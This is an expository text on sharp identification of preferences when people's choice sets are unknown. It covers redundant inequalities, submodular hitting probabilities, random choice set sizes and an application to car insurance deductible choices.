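Economists have looked for a general way to find the shortest list of inequalities that implies all the others. Galichon and Henry introduced the idea in 2011 and showed that, in models with a suitable order, the length of such a list grows only in proportion to the number of outcomes. Luo and Wang, in *Core Determining Class*, gave an algorithm for finding the shortest list. They proved that, apart from degenerate cases, this list depends on which outcomes are possible together, not on how often people choose them.

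Luo, Ponomarev and Wang (2025), in *Selecting Inequalities for Sharp Identification in Models with Set-Valued Predictions*, provide a simpler test and a faster algorithm. The test uses the network of tanks, pipes and buckets from the proof of Artstein's theorem. Suppose the whole network is connected, and take a group K whose hitting probability is below 1. K belongs on the shortest list if both of the following parts of the network are connected:

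- the buckets in K, with every tank that has a pipe to one of them
- the buckets outside K, with every tank that has no pipe to K.

If either part falls into separate pieces, the inequality for K is redundant.

The group {c1, c4} fails because, in this part of the network, the {c1, c2} tank connects only to c1 and the {c3, c4} tank only to c4. The group {c2} fails because the only tank left outside it, {c3, c4}, has no pipe to c1. The groups {c1}, {c1, c2}, {c4} and {c3, c4} pass, so the four inequalities for the broadband plans are the shortest list. Each of them is the only one violated for some sales figures.

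Luo and colleagues show that the number of inequalities needed depends heavily on the model. Four firms that each decide whether to enter a market can produce 16 outcomes, which give 65,534 inequalities. If the firms compete, 94 of these are enough, but if each firm's entry helps the others, at least 23,770 are needed. When firms compete, the outcomes that are possible together always have the same number of entrants, so the network splits into small separate parts. When firms help one another, these outcomes differ in the number of entrants, which keeps the whole network connected.

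Their algorithm builds the necessary groups one at a time instead of examining every possible group. In their examples, it took at most a few seconds whenever the shortest list had fewer than 1,000 inequalities. The analyst can reuse the list for every candidate preference distribution, as long as the same sets D* remain possible.

Some models, such as the *mixed logit*, have no redundancy to exploit. In a mixed logit, tastes vary from person to person, and every option also has its own random term in each person's utility. These random terms make every ranking possible, so any group of |D| − κ + 1 options can be someone's D*. Unless κ = |D|, the connection test then keeps every group with fewer than κ options. For 17 options and κ = 5, the shortest list has 3,213 groups.

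### Finding a violated inequality without a list

To check whether a preference distribution is in the region, an analyst only needs to find the group K with the lowest value of T(K) − Pr(d in K). The distribution is outside the region if this value is negative and inside it otherwise, because every inequality holds when the lowest value is at least zero.

A search for the lowest value could be hopeless if T changed erratically from group to group. It does not, because T has a stronger property than subadditivity. Henry and colleagues define a function as *submodular* if, for any two groups A and B,

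T(A ∪ B) + T(A ∩ B) ≤ T(A) + T(B),

where A ∩ B contains the options that are in both groups. T satisfies this because the right-hand side exceeds the left by exactly the probability that D* meets both A and B but contains none of the options they share. When A and B have no option in common, T(A ∩ B) is 0 and the condition reduces to subadditivity.

Submodularity means that adding an option to a larger group raises T by no more than adding it to a smaller group. With p = 0.4, q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, adding c2 to an empty group raises T by 0.5. Adding it to {c1} raises T by only 0.1, because the customers in the {c1, c2} group already count toward T.

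A subadditive function can increase more when a later option is added than when an earlier one is. For example, a function that equals 1 for any single option, 1 for any pair and 2 for all three options is subadditive, but adding a second option does not raise it and adding a third raises it by 1. With a function like this, an analyst could learn little about large groups from small ones.

A group's observed share is the sum of its options' shares, so subtracting it from T leaves a function that is still submodular. General methods can minimize such a function efficiently. Luo and colleagues cite one whose worst-case running time, excluding the time to compute T, grows with the sixth power of the number of options. With 17 options, that power is about 24 million, far more than the number of groups, so checking every group may be faster. With 101 options, it is about 10^12, while the number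 of groups is about 10^30.

Henry and colleagues use the *max-flow min-cut theorem* to check whether a model fits by finding the most water that can flow through the network. For p = 0.4, q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the {c1, c2} tank can fill c1 with 0.3 and send its last 0.1 to c2. The {c2, c3} tank adds another 0.1 to c2, which needs 0.4 and is still 0.2 short. Both tanks with pipes to c2 are now empty, and one of them also supplied c1. Tracing these pipes back gives the group {c1, c2}, whose inequality fails by the 0.2 that c2 is missing. The same calculation therefore tests the preference distribution and finds the group that rules it out.

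The network needs a tank for every possible D*, and there may be too many to list. The scoring test by Barseghyan and colleagues avoids listing the groups. It compares the scores of the options people chose with the highest scores available in their D*.

Splitting the scores into layers shows how they relate to groups. Suppose c1 and c2 score 2, c3 scores 1 and c4 scores 0. The options with a score of at least 2 are {c1, c2}, and those with a score of at least 1 are {c1, c2, c3}. A person's score is the number of these two groups that contain the chosen plan. The average score of the chosen plans is therefore the sum of the shares of people choosing from each group, 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6. The average of the highest available scores is T({c1, c2}) + T({c1, c2, c3}) = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Since 1.6 is greater than 1.5, at least one of the two groups must violate its inequality. The group {c1, c2} does,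 because 0.7 is greater than 0.5.

The same argument works for any scores, so the scoring test gives the same answer as the full list. Its advantage is that scores can change gradually, while an option is either in a group or not. The analyst looks for the scores with the largest gap between the two averages. Because T is submodular, a search that keeps increasing the gap cannot get stuck before it reaches the maximum. Doubling all the scores would double the gap, so Barseghyan and colleagues limit their overall size. If the largest gap is zero, the preference distribution is in the region.

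### How long the calculations take

Barseghyan and colleagues timed their method on a single workstation. The table shows simulations in which every household considered all the options, but the analyst assumed only that each considered at least κ of them. The number of inequalities is about a hundred times the number of groups, because each group's inequality has to hold at different prices.

| Model | Options | κ | Inequalities | Seconds per candidate | Total time |
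|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered deductibles | 101 | 10 | 1,818 | 0.005 | 4 minutes |
| Ordered deductibles | 101 | 50 | 9,898 | 0.030 | 8 minutes |
| Ordered deductibles | 101 | 90 | 17,978 | 0.058 | 6 minutes |
| Mixed logit | 7 | 5 | 9,898 | 0.03 | 7 minutes |
| Mixed logit | 12 | 5 | 80,093 | 0.28 | 2 hours |
| Mixed logit | 17 | 5 | 324,513 | 1.73 | 19.4 hours |

With ordered options, the computation took only minutes, even for 101 deductibles. Of the three runs, the one with κ = 90 had the most inequalities and took longest to test each candidate preference distribution, but it finished before the run with κ = 50. Its region was smaller, and the program concentrates its search around the region, so it had to test only 3,667 candidates, compared with 32,936 for κ = 10.

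The mixed logit with 17 options took most of a day to run. Barseghyan and colleagues chose 17 because Abaluck and Adams had limited their analysis to 17 American prescription drug plans to keep the computation manageable. Memory was also a constraint at this size, and the program could use only half of the workstation's 24 processor cores.

Computing time depends on how hard the hitting probabilities are to calculate, as well as on the number of inequalities. With 17 options, each person in the mixed logit has 18 unobserved characteristics, which are their risk aversion and a random term for each option. Averaging over all 18 by brute force would be very slow. But for a given level of risk aversion, the logit has a simple formula for the probability that an option is the best in any set. Barseghyan and colleagues combine these probabilities to get the probability of each possible D*, so the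 computer has to average only over risk aversion.

For example, suppose four options, c1 to c4, are equally attractive, and we want the probability that c1 and c2 are the two best. Option c1 beats both c3 and c4 with probability 1/3, and so does c2. At least one of c1 and c2 beats them both exactly when the overall favourite is c1 or c2, which has probability 1/2. The probability that c1 and c2 both beat c3 and c4 is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. This matches a direct count, since there are six equally likely pairs.

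The number of candidates also grows quickly with the number of preference parameters. Henry and colleagues estimate that a reasonably fine grid over five parameters has tens of billions of points. They therefore allow for sampling error once, before the search, so that at each point they only have to check whether the inequalities hold.

### What an analyst loses by dropping inequalities

If the full calculation is too slow, Barseghyan and colleagues suggest using an outer region based on fewer inequalities, but the resulting bounds can be much wider. Without the inequality for the pair {c1, c2}, the broadband company could conclude only that at most 60% of its customers have c3 and c4 as their two best plans, although the true limit is 30%.

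The loss depends on which inequalities the analyst drops and is hard to judge in advance. Luo and colleagues write that researchers often choose inequalities by intuition or experience. Luo and colleagues warn that leaving out one important inequality can lose a lot of information, and that a very narrow outer region may indicate that the model is wrong, a problem that Kédagni, Li and Mourifié studied.

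The broadband plans show how this can happen. Suppose the company also assumes that more customers have c3 and c4 as their two best plans than have c1 and c2, so that r is greater than p. The full set of inequalities rules this out, because it implies that p is at least 0.3 and r is at most 0.3. The inequalities for single plans are consistent with the assumption as long as p is at least 0.3 and below 0.5. An analyst who used only those inequalities would not notice the problem and would report that range for p, which is narrower than the correct range of 0.3 to 0.7 and rests on an assumption that the company's records contradict.

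In a limited sample, each observed share contains some sampling error, so an analyst who checks more inequalities may have to allow a larger margin for one of them to fail by chance. A higher κ adds inequalities, and Barseghyan and colleagues note that the larger margin could offset the gain from raising κ, though it did not in their simulations. Even redundant inequalities might help in a finite sample, and Luo and colleagues leave open when an analyst should keep them.

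## When the number of options considered is random

The broadband bounds assume only that every customer considered at least three of the four plans. Some customers may have considered three and others four, and the bounds hold whatever the proportions. An analyst who knows more about these numbers can sometimes learn more. There are three cases:

- The number of options varies in any way above the minimum κ, and it may depend on people's tastes.
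- The number is random and unrelated to tastes, but the analyst does not know how likely each number is.
- The number is random and unrelated to tastes, and the analyst knows how likely each number is.

Theorem 3.1 already covers the case where the number of options considered varies without restriction. The other two cases require the further assumption that the size of a choice set is unrelated to tastes.

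### Size unrelated to tastes

Barseghyan and colleagues call this restriction Assumption 3.1. Let πₙ be the probability that a person's choice set has exactly n options, where n runs from κ to |D|. The assumption is that

Pr(size = n | x, tastes) = Pr(size = n | x) = πₙ(x),

where x stands for everything the analyst observes about the person, such as age and the prices they face. Older customers may consider fewer plans than younger ones, but among customers with the same x, those who love speed must be as likely to consider all four plans as those who do not.

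The assumption restricts only how many options people consider. Two customers who each consider three plans may miss different ones, and which plans they miss may depend on their tastes.

A person who considers exactly n options chooses one of their best |D| − n + 1. Let D*ₙ be this set and Tₙ(K) the probability that it contains an option in K. Corollary 3.1 describes the sharp identification region for preferences and size probabilities together. It contains every combination of the two for which

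Pr(d in K) ≤ Σ πₙ Tₙ(K), summed over n from κ to |D|, for every group K.

As before, the inequalities must hold separately for each x. In the broadband example only two sizes are possible, so the condition becomes

Pr(d in K) ≤ (1 − π₄) T₃(K) + π₄ T₄(K).

T₃(K) is the share of customers with at least one of their two best plans in K, and T₄(K) is the share whose favourite plan is in K.

The right-hand side is still the hitting probability of a set of possible choices, which now depends on random draws of both tastes and size, so Artstein's theorem applies directly. It is also still subadditive. For each size n, the value of Tₙ for two groups together is at most the sum of their separate values, and this remains true after weighting by πₙ and summing over sizes. Inequalities for pairs of plans can therefore still rule out preferences that satisfy every single-plan inequality. But the double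 counting shrinks as π₄ rises, because a customer who considers all four plans has only one possible choice. The four single-plan hitting probabilities add up to 2 when everyone considers three plans, and to 1.5 when half consider three and half consider all four.

### Larger groups now matter

When the analyst knew only the minimum size, groups of κ or more options added no information, because every such group contains at least one option from each person's D*. This is no longer true for people who consider more than κ options. A customer who considers all four plans and likes c4 best will certainly take c4, so T₄({c1, c2, c3}) is below 1 if anyone likes c4 best.

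Suppose that p = 0.4, q = 0.4 and r = 0.2, and that the shares of customers who like c1, c2, c3 and c4 best are 0.30, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20. The inequality for {c1, c2, c3} is then

0.90 ≤ (1 − π₄) + 0.80π₄,

so π₄ is at most 0.5. The inequalities for single plans and pairs would have allowed values up to 0.8. The larger group gives a tighter limit because 20% of customers like c4 best and only 10% have it. At least half of the people who like c4 best must therefore have missed it. Since size is unrelated to tastes, at least half of all customers must have missed a plan.

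These extra groups add to the computation. In the insurance data, with five deductibles and κ = 3, six groups were enough to bound preferences. Barseghyan and colleagues needed 17 groups to bound the share of households that considered all five deductibles, and 15 to bound the share that considered four.

### Why the bounds on preferences stay the same

Assumption 3.1 does not narrow the bounds on preferences if the size probabilities are unknown. Considering one more option removes the lowest-ranked option from a person's set of possible choices, so Tₙ(K) never rises as n increases. The weighted average in Corollary 3.1 therefore never exceeds T(K) for the minimum size κ. Any preference distribution that satisfies Corollary 3.1 for some size probabilities also satisfies Theorem 3.1.

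The converse holds because the analyst can put all the weight on the smallest size, κ. If everyone considers exactly κ options, the weighted average equals the right-hand side of Theorem 3.1, and size is unrelated to tastes because it does not vary. Every preference distribution that Theorem 3.1 allows is therefore still possible.

In the broadband example, no purchase can show that a customer considered all four plans, because a customer who chose their favourite may have missed a plan they would not have chosen anyway.

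The argument depends on π_κ = 1 being possible. An analyst who knew that at least a certain share of people considered more than κ options might obtain narrower bounds on preferences.

### What choices show about the number of options

Corollary 3.1 can still give information about choice set sizes. Barseghyan and colleagues show that it gives a lower bound on the share of people with the minimum number of options, κ, and an upper bound on the share with each larger number. When κ is below |D|, the upper bound on the first share is trivially one and the lower bound on each of the others is trivially zero, because everyone may have exactly κ options.

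To find the largest possible share of people with n options, the analyst assumes that everyone else has κ options, because the smallest choice sets are compatible with the widest range of choices. To find the smallest possible share with κ options, the analyst assumes that everyone else has κ + 1.

Suppose the company has learned from another source that p = 0.4, q = 0.4 and r = 0.2, and that the shares of customers who like c1, c2, c3 and c4 best are 0.20, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15. The inequality for c1 is

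0.30 ≤ 0.40(1 − π₄) + 0.20π₄,

so at most half of the customers considered all four plans. Only 20% of customers like c1 best, but 30% have it. The other 10% must rank c1 second and have missed c2. A total of 20% rank c1 second, so at least half of that group missed a plan, and by Assumption 3.1 the same is true of the whole population.

The pair {c1, c2} gives the same limit of one half, and no other group gives a lower one. The limit is attainable. Suppose half the customers consider everything and take their favourites. In the other half, everyone in the {c1, c2} group takes c1 and everyone in the {c2, c3} group takes c2. In the {c3, c4} group, three-quarters take c3 and the rest take c4. Together these choices reproduce the company's records.

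This limit disappears if the company does not know its customers' preferences. The shares of customers who like each plan best could be 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, the same as the shares in the records. Everyone could then have considered all four plans and chosen their favourite, so the upper bound on π₄ is 1.

The data can limit π₄ only if the model of preferences rules out such a perfect match. Suppose c3 is nobody's favourite because another plan is always better value. The 20% of customers who have c3 must then all have missed a plan. If at most half of all customers rank c3 second, at least 40% of that half must have missed their favourite, so π₄ is at most 0.6. The insurance data contain a deductible of this kind, which helps explain why Barseghyan and colleagues can limit the share of households that considered all five deductibles to 24%.

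### When the analyst knows the size distribution

Knowing the probability of each choice set size can narrow the bounds on preferences. Suppose the company knows that half of its customers considered all four plans, and that the number of plans they considered was unrelated to their tastes. Then at least half of the people who like c1 best must have chosen it. Since only 30% of customers have c1, at most 60% can like it best. The limit was 70% when the company knew only that everyone considered at least three plans.

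The table shows how the range depends on the share of customers known to have considered all four plans.

| Known share who considered all four | Share who like c1 best |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 70% |
| 40% | 0% to 70% |
| 50% | 0% to 60% |
| 80% | 20% to 37.5% |
| 100% | 30% |

The 40% of customers who considered everything don't change the range. If 70% of customers liked c1 best and 40% of those considered everything, at least 28% of all customers would take c1, which is consistent with the records.

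The lower limit in the fourth row is 20% because few customers could have taken c1 as a second choice. At most 70% have c1 among their two best plans, and only a fifth of those missed a plan, so at most 14% of all customers took c1 after missing a plan. The rest of those who took c1, at least 16% of all customers, must have considered all four plans and liked c1 best. They are 80% of the people who like c1 best, so that whole group must be at least 20% of customers.

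The ranges for p, q and r do not change. For any values that satisfied the earlier inequalities, every customer could have taken their favourite plan, in which case the number of plans they considered would make no difference. Knowing the sizes helps the company separate first choices from second choices, but does not help it find out which two plans people like best.

A record of which customers considered all four plans would be much more useful than the overall share. Those customers' purchases would show their favourites directly, and under Assumption 3.1 the same first-choice shares would apply to everyone else.

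### When people with strong tastes search less

Whether the size of the choice set is unrelated to tastes depends on how people come to consider their options. A shopper might decide in advance to look at three plans and pick them at random because they have no reason to prefer one before looking. Barseghyan and colleagues connect this pattern with *simultaneous search*. Assumption 3.1 may be reasonable if the decision to look at three plans depends only on how much time the shopper has.

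In *sequential search*, the shopper looks at one plan at a time and stops when another look no longer seems worthwhile. The number of plans considered then depends on how much the shopper likes the ones already seen. Cash constraints could also link the number of plans considered to tastes. Molinari mentions them as a factor that affects both people's preferences and the options open to them, and that the analyst may not observe.

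Suppose 70% of the broadband customers like c1 best, and they want speed so much that many of them take the first fast plan they find. Three-sevenths of these customers consider all four plans and take c1. The rest don't consider c1 and take c2. The other 30% care less about speed. Two-thirds of them consider all four plans, but all of them take their favourite, which is c3 for 20% of all customers and c4 for 10%.

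These choices match the company's records, and half of all customers considered all four plans. But the proportion is 43% among those who like c1 best and 67% among the rest. A company that knew the overall proportion and assumed it was the same whatever customers preferred would report that at most 60% like c1 best, when the true share is 70%. The company could not detect the mistake from its records, because other preferences could produce the same records without any link between tastes and the number of plans considered.

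The bounds on size are also sensitive to the assumption. In the earlier example, where 20% of customers like c1 best, the limit of one half on π₄ depends on it. Without the assumption, the company could conclude only that 25% of customers took their second-best plan:

- 10% took c1 and like c2 best
- 10% took c2 and like c3 best
- 5% took c3 and like c4 best.

The other 75% may have considered everything.

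The bounds on preferences from Theorem 3.1 do not depend on Assumption 3.1. An analyst who does use the assumption can make it more plausible by comparing similar people. For example, if the company knows which customers work from home, the number of options customers consider needs to be unrelated to their tastes only within each group.

Tastes can affect which options people consider even when everyone considers the same number. Barseghyan and colleagues simulated this with households that each considered 30 of 101 deductibles, and set κ to 30. When households considered a random 30, the estimates of risk aversion were quite precise. In a second case, the less risk-averse half of households considered only the 30 highest deductibles and the more risk-averse half only the 30 lowest. The estimated region still contained the true values, but it was larger and allowed for more variation in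 risk aversion. They suggest that risk-averse households could not move to a high deductible when prices rose, so their choices responded less to prices and revealed less about their tastes. The difference in size between the two cases' regions was smaller when households considered 70 deductibles.

### People with only one option

Some people have only one option, such as tenants whose landlord has installed a single broadband plan for the whole building. Including them lowers the minimum choice set size, κ, to 1, and that minimum alone no longer restricts preferences. Barseghyan and colleagues show that the inequalities still restrict preferences if the analyst knows an upper limit, π₁, on the probability that a person has only one option.

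They state this limit for every person. Whatever someone's tastes, the probability that they have a single option is at most π₁. The inequality becomes

Pr(d in K) ≤ π₁ + (1 − π₁)T(K),

where T(K) is the hitting probability for people with at least κ options. They give the formula for κ = 2, but the reasoning is the same for a higher minimum. Everyone whose D* contains an option in K could have chosen from K, and their share is T(K). The remaining 1 − T(K) can choose from K only if they have a single option, which happens to at most a fraction π₁ of them. Adding T(K) and π₁(1 − T(K)) gives the right-hand side.

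A limit may instead hold only on average. A survey might find that 10% of customers live in buildings with one plan, without showing whether those customers have the same tastes as everyone else. All of the single-option choice sets could then belong to people whose preferences conflict with their purchases. The inequality is weaker in this case:

Pr(d in K) ≤ min(1, π₁ + T(K)).

The minimum π₁ can depend heavily on whether the limit applies on average or to each person. Suppose p = 0.4, q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, which the inequality for {c1, c2} ruled out when everyone considered at least three plans. Under that condition, only 50% of customers could have chosen c1 or c2, but 70% did. The extra 20% must like c3 and c4 best and have had c1 or c2 as their only option. If the limit applies on average, π₁ = 0.2 is enough to explain the records. If it applies to each person, π₁ must be at least 0.4,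 because these customers make up 40% of the half of the population that likes c3 and c4 best.

The next table gives the range for p when at most 10% of customers have a single option and the rest consider at least three plans.

| Assumption about single options | Range for p |
|---|---|
| Nobody has only one option | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| At most 10% for each person | 0.22 to 0.78 |
| At most 10% on average | 0.20 to 0.80 |

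The average formula must hold because anyone who chooses from K either has an option from K in their D* or considers only one option. Conversely, Strassen's theorem implies that if the inequality holds for every K, some way of matching people to options reproduces the observed shares while giving at most π₁ of the population an option outside their D*. Artstein's theorem is the case π₁ = 0.

The result follows from *optimal transport*, the theory of how to move given amounts from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. *Coupling Theory, Optimal Transport, and Strassen's Theorem for Eventual Domination* (2025) describes this as the natural setting for asking whether such a matching exists. Here the sources are the groups of customers with each possible D*, and the destinations are the plans. Sending a customer to a plan in their D* costs 0, and sending them to any other plan costs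 1. The lowest total cost is therefore the smallest share of customers who must have had a single option.

*An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (Galichon and Henry, 2026) explains a theorem by Leonid Kantorovich that gives another way to find this cost. If a carrier charges separately for loading and unloading, and the two charges on any route can add up to no more than the cost of that route, then the most the carrier can collect in total equals the lowest cost of transport.

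For any group K, the carrier could charge 1 to unload at an option in K and pay back 1 for loading from any D* that contains an option in K. These charges add up to 1 only on routes into K from a D* with no option in K, which cost 1, and to 0 or less on every other route. The carrier collects a total of Pr(d in K) − T(K). When every cost is 0 or 1, charges of this kind are enough to reach the highest total. The smallest possible share of people with a single option is therefore the largest amount by which any inequality fails, or zero if none fails. For p = 0.4, q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, that share is 0.2, the amount by which the inequality for {c1, c2} fails.

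The same distinction between limits applies to survey errors. *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, uses a 1990 survey of older people in which 7.3% reported needing help with bathing or showering. If at most a quarter of all respondents answered wrongly, the true share could be as high as 32.3%, because all the wrong answers might have come from people who needed help. If at most a quarter of those who needed help answered wrongly, at least three-quarters of them reported it, so the true share is at most 9.7%.

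An analyst who has only an overall figure for single-option choice sets should therefore use the average formula. To use the tighter formula, the company would need evidence that customers with little interest in speed have a probability of at most π₁ of living in a building where the only plan available is a fast one.

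## What the bounds show in data on insurance choices

Barseghyan and colleagues applied their bounds to a large American insurer's records of 112,011 households that first bought collision cover between 1998 and 2007. This cover pays for collision damage to the household's own car, minus the deductible, whoever was at fault. The feasible set contained five deductibles: $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000.

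The records show what each deductible would have cost each household and which one it chose, but not which ones it considered. A sales agent may have quoted only some of them, and some households may have ignored the $1,000 deductible because they could not have paid that much after an accident. Barseghyan and colleagues used only each household's first purchase, since households may renew a policy without reconsidering the deductible.

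In the model, a household always pays its premium and also pays the deductible if it has an accident. The model assumes that households ignore the possibility of a second claim in the same year, that every claim exceeds the deductible, and that the choice of deductible does not affect the risk of an accident. The annual probability of a claim, estimated for each household from the insurer's claims records, averages 8.8%.

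Households with the same prices and claim probability then differ only in ν, the *coefficient of absolute risk aversion*. If a household has a 10% chance of losing $1,000, it loses $100 on average, and its *risk premium* is how much more than $100 it would pay to avoid the gamble. The risk premium is zero if ν = 0, $59 if ν = 0.001 and $823 if ν = 0.03, the highest value that Barseghyan and colleagues allow. They assume that ν follows a beta distribution, whose flexible shape depends on two parameters, so the analyst has to learn only those two numbers about preferences.

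The analysis sets κ = 3, which allows up to two deductibles to be missing from a household's choice set. Even so, no permitted value of ν could explain the choices of 121 households. Dropping them leaves 111,890 households.

### What a choice of deductible reveals

Of these households, 65.4% took the $500 deductible. On average, moving from $500 to $1,000 would have saved a household $49 a year in premiums and, at an 8.8% claim probability, raised its expected payments after accidents by $44 a year. Moving from $500 to $250 would have added $65 to the premium and lowered expected payments by only $22. At these averages, a household that considers all five deductibles takes $500 if its risk premium for the gamble above is between about $8 and $300. A single choice of $500 therefore reveals little about a household's risk aversion, and even less if the household may not have considered the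 $1,000 deductible.

Price differences help narrow this down. The insurer sets a base price for each household, multiplies it by a fixed factor for each deductible and adds a small fee, so doubling the base price doubles all the gaps between premiums. If the $1,000 deductible saves $98 instead of $49 relative to the $500 deductible, a household with average claim risk that considers both and still takes the $500 one must have a risk premium of at least about $75. Higher claim risk lowers this minimum, because a household that expects more accidents has less to gain from a high deductible.

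Households responded to price. Among those with the lowest claim risk, 2.9% of the eighth facing the lowest prices chose the $1,000 deductible, compared with 21.9% of the eighth facing the highest prices.

These comparisons are informative only if households at different prices have similar tastes. Barseghyan and colleagues assume that ν has the same distribution at every price and claim probability, so a single distribution must satisfy the inequalities in all 64 combinations of price and risk, and for all households together. But insurers base prices on drivers' characteristics, some of which may be related to tastes, so Barseghyan and colleagues repeated the analysis separately by the main driver's sex, age and insurance score, a measure of risk based on credit history.

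### Allowing for sampling error

The 64 groups contain between 660 and 2,901 households each, so observed shares could violate an inequality by chance even at the true preferences. To account for this, Barseghyan and colleagues use a method that Andrews and Shi published in 2013. For each candidate preference distribution, they find the largest violation among the 390 inequalities, relative to its sampling error. They then resample the data 1,000 times to estimate how large a violation chance alone could produce, giving little weight to inequalities that hold by a wide margin. The candidates whose violations are within this limit form a 95% confidence set. A second method, by Kaido, Molinari and Stoye, gives an interval for one quantity, such as the mean of ν. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of that quantity among candidates that satisfy every inequality to within an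 allowance for sampling error. This allowance has to be large enough for only one quantity, so the interval is shorter than one read off the edges of the full confidence set.

For some candidates, all the inequalities hold in the sample without any allowance for error. The data are therefore consistent with the whole model, including the assumption that everyone considered at least three deductibles.

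*Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) deals with the easier case in which the analyst knows the choice sets. It looks for the highest value a quantity can take across all preference distributions that reproduce the choice probabilities.

### How much households dislike risk

The mean of ν lies between 0.00105 and 0.00347, which corresponds to a risk premium of $62 to $307. The table compares this result with two models that specify how choice sets form. Both keep the minimum choice set size of three and assume choice sets are unrelated to risk aversion. In the first, all choice sets of the same size are equally likely. In the second, each deductible has its own probability of entering a choice set. All the figures are 95% confidence intervals for the risk premium.

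| Assumption about choice sets | At the mean of ν | At the 25th percentile | At the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three deductibles | $62–$307 | $0–$78 | $79–$454 |
| Equally likely sets | $115–$117 | $86–$88 | $142–$145 |
| Separate probability for each deductible | $211–$216 | $40–$43 | $333–$340 |

The two more specific models give very precise estimates that differ by almost $100. They use the same households and the same utility function, so the difference comes entirely from their assumptions about choice sets. The model with equally likely sets is also inconsistent with the data. Its risk premium at the 25th percentile is at least $86, but the bounds allow at most $78.

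Barseghyan and colleagues emphasize the lower ends of their intervals. At the 25th percentile the lower end is less than half a cent, so a quarter of the households may have been practically indifferent to risk. Earlier studies assumed that everyone considered every deductible, and many of their estimates of risk aversion seemed implausibly high. For example, Cohen and Einav's 2007 estimate of mean risk aversion in Israeli car insurance corresponds to a risk premium of $267.

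However, $267 also lies within the new bounds, so they do not rule out strong risk aversion. They show only that it is not needed to explain the choices.

Distorted probabilities, like limited choice sets, may explain purchases that look too cautious. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2011) used deductible choices to estimate a model in which people may distort probabilities. A household that treats a 9% chance of an accident as if it were 15% will pay more for a low deductible even if it does not dislike risk. The published version, from 2013, estimated a risk premium of $68 from risk aversion alone and $91 including the distortion. The first figure is close to the lower bound of $62 that the 2021 study obtained with undistorted probabilities and unknown choice sets. An analyst who leaves out either explanation may attribute its effects to the other,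 or to risk aversion.

The results for subgroups are mostly similar, but the lower bound at the mean falls from about $60 to about $20 for households with young drivers or low insurance scores. Among households with young drivers, the risk premium may be as low as 17 cents even at the 75th percentile.

### How many households missed a deductible

At most 24% of households considered all five deductibles, so at least 76% missed one or two. At least 11% missed two. These bounds assume that the number of deductibles a household considers is unrelated to its tastes, as in Corollary 3.1, and that every household considers at least three (κ = 3). If some households considered only two, their smaller choice sets could explain a wider range of purchases, and the 76% lower bound might fall.

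Part of the evidence comes from the $200 deductible, which 15.2% of households chose although it was almost never the best of the five. For every household, lowering the deductible from $250 to $200 cost the same as lowering it from $200 to $100. Suppose each step cost $10. A household that cares only about average cost gains from the first step, which saves $50 after an accident, if its claim probability is above 20%. It gains from the second step, which saves a further $100, if that probability is above 10%. Any household that gains from the first step therefore gains from the second and should take the $100 deductible. A household that does not gain from the first step should prefer $250 to $200.

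Strong risk aversion can break this pattern because it gives extra weight to the largest losses. Barseghyan and colleagues checked every household at many values of ν and found that the $200 deductible was best in 0.001% of cases, all with ν of at least 0.0115. A household with that value would pay about $800 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. But a household with modest risk aversion might well take the $200 deductible if it had not considered the $100 or $250 one.

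Only 15.2% of households chose the $200 deductible, but the choice was more common in some groups. Where prices were lowest and claim risk highest, 39.4% chose it, and virtually none of these households can have considered all five deductibles. Barseghyan and colleagues assume that the share with a full choice set is the same at every price and claim risk. Ignoring sampling error, this group alone therefore limits that share to about 61% for all households. The other inequalities lower the limit to 24%, so at least 76% of households did not consider all five deductibles, far more than the 15.2% that chose the $200 one.

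Violations of the *law of demand* are further evidence that not everyone considered all five deductibles. If everyone had, high deductibles should be more popular in groups with higher prices and lower claim risk. Barseghyan and colleagues compared pairs of groups and found the opposite in 61 cases, or 3%.

They also tested a stronger requirement. With full choice sets, households choose a given deductible when their ν falls within an interval that depends on price and claim risk. If the interval for a deductible in one group lies inside the interval for a deductible in another group, the first deductible should not have a larger share. Including comparisons that combine neighbouring deductibles, they found 44,847 violations, or 15%.

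Some of these violations may be due to chance. Among households in the third eighth by price and the fourth eighth by claim risk, 1.4% took the $1,000 deductible. The law of demand predicts a lower share in the second eighth by price and the fifth by claim risk, but 2.2% took it there. With about 1,500 households in the first group and 1,300 in the second, a difference of this size could arise by chance. Households may also know things about their driving that do not appear in the insurer's claims records. The counts do not account for sampling error, but the limit of 24% does.

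### Errors or unseen options

The data contradict some versions of the explanation that households considered all five deductibles but chose badly. The simplest version is a *trembling-hand* model, in which people usually take the best option but sometimes pick one at random. If households chose the $200 deductible only through random picks, they would choose each of the other deductibles at least as often. But 15.2% of households chose the $200 deductible, and only 1.1% chose the $100 deductible.

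Logit and probit models allow for errors by adding a random term to the value of each option. In the standard versions, these terms have the same distribution for every option, so a household may choose a worse option over a better one but is more likely to choose the better one. Barseghyan and colleagues show in their supplement that, with full choice sets, the $100 and $250 deductibles together must then sell more than the $200 deductible, because for each household one or the other is better than the $200 one. In the data, the two together had 14.8% of sales, and the $200 deductible had 15.2%.

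A gap of 0.4 percentage points would be weak evidence on its own, but the gap is much wider in some parts of the data. Among the third of households with the oldest drivers, 26.2% took the $200 deductible and 19.2% took one of the other two. Where prices and claim risk were both lowest, the figures were 31.2% and 22.2%. The youngest third of drivers would pass this test, since 6.9% took the $200 deductible and 10.8% took one of the other two.

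The same result rules out the choice-set model in which all sets of a given size are equally likely, because that model also implies that a better option sells more than a worse one. A model in which households often overlook the $100 and $250 deductibles but notice the $200 one can fit the sales. Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, report that models with additive errors or trembling hands often fail to match insurance choices, and that this holds for a whole class of utility functions.

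Mistaken beliefs about accidents do not explain why households choose the $200 deductible either. The comparison of steps above shows that this deductible is never best for a household indifferent to risk, whatever claim probability the household has in mind. By the same comparison, under the model's utility function, the $200 deductible can be best only if ν exceeds about 0.0096, again at any claim probability. A household with that ν would pay about $760 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000.

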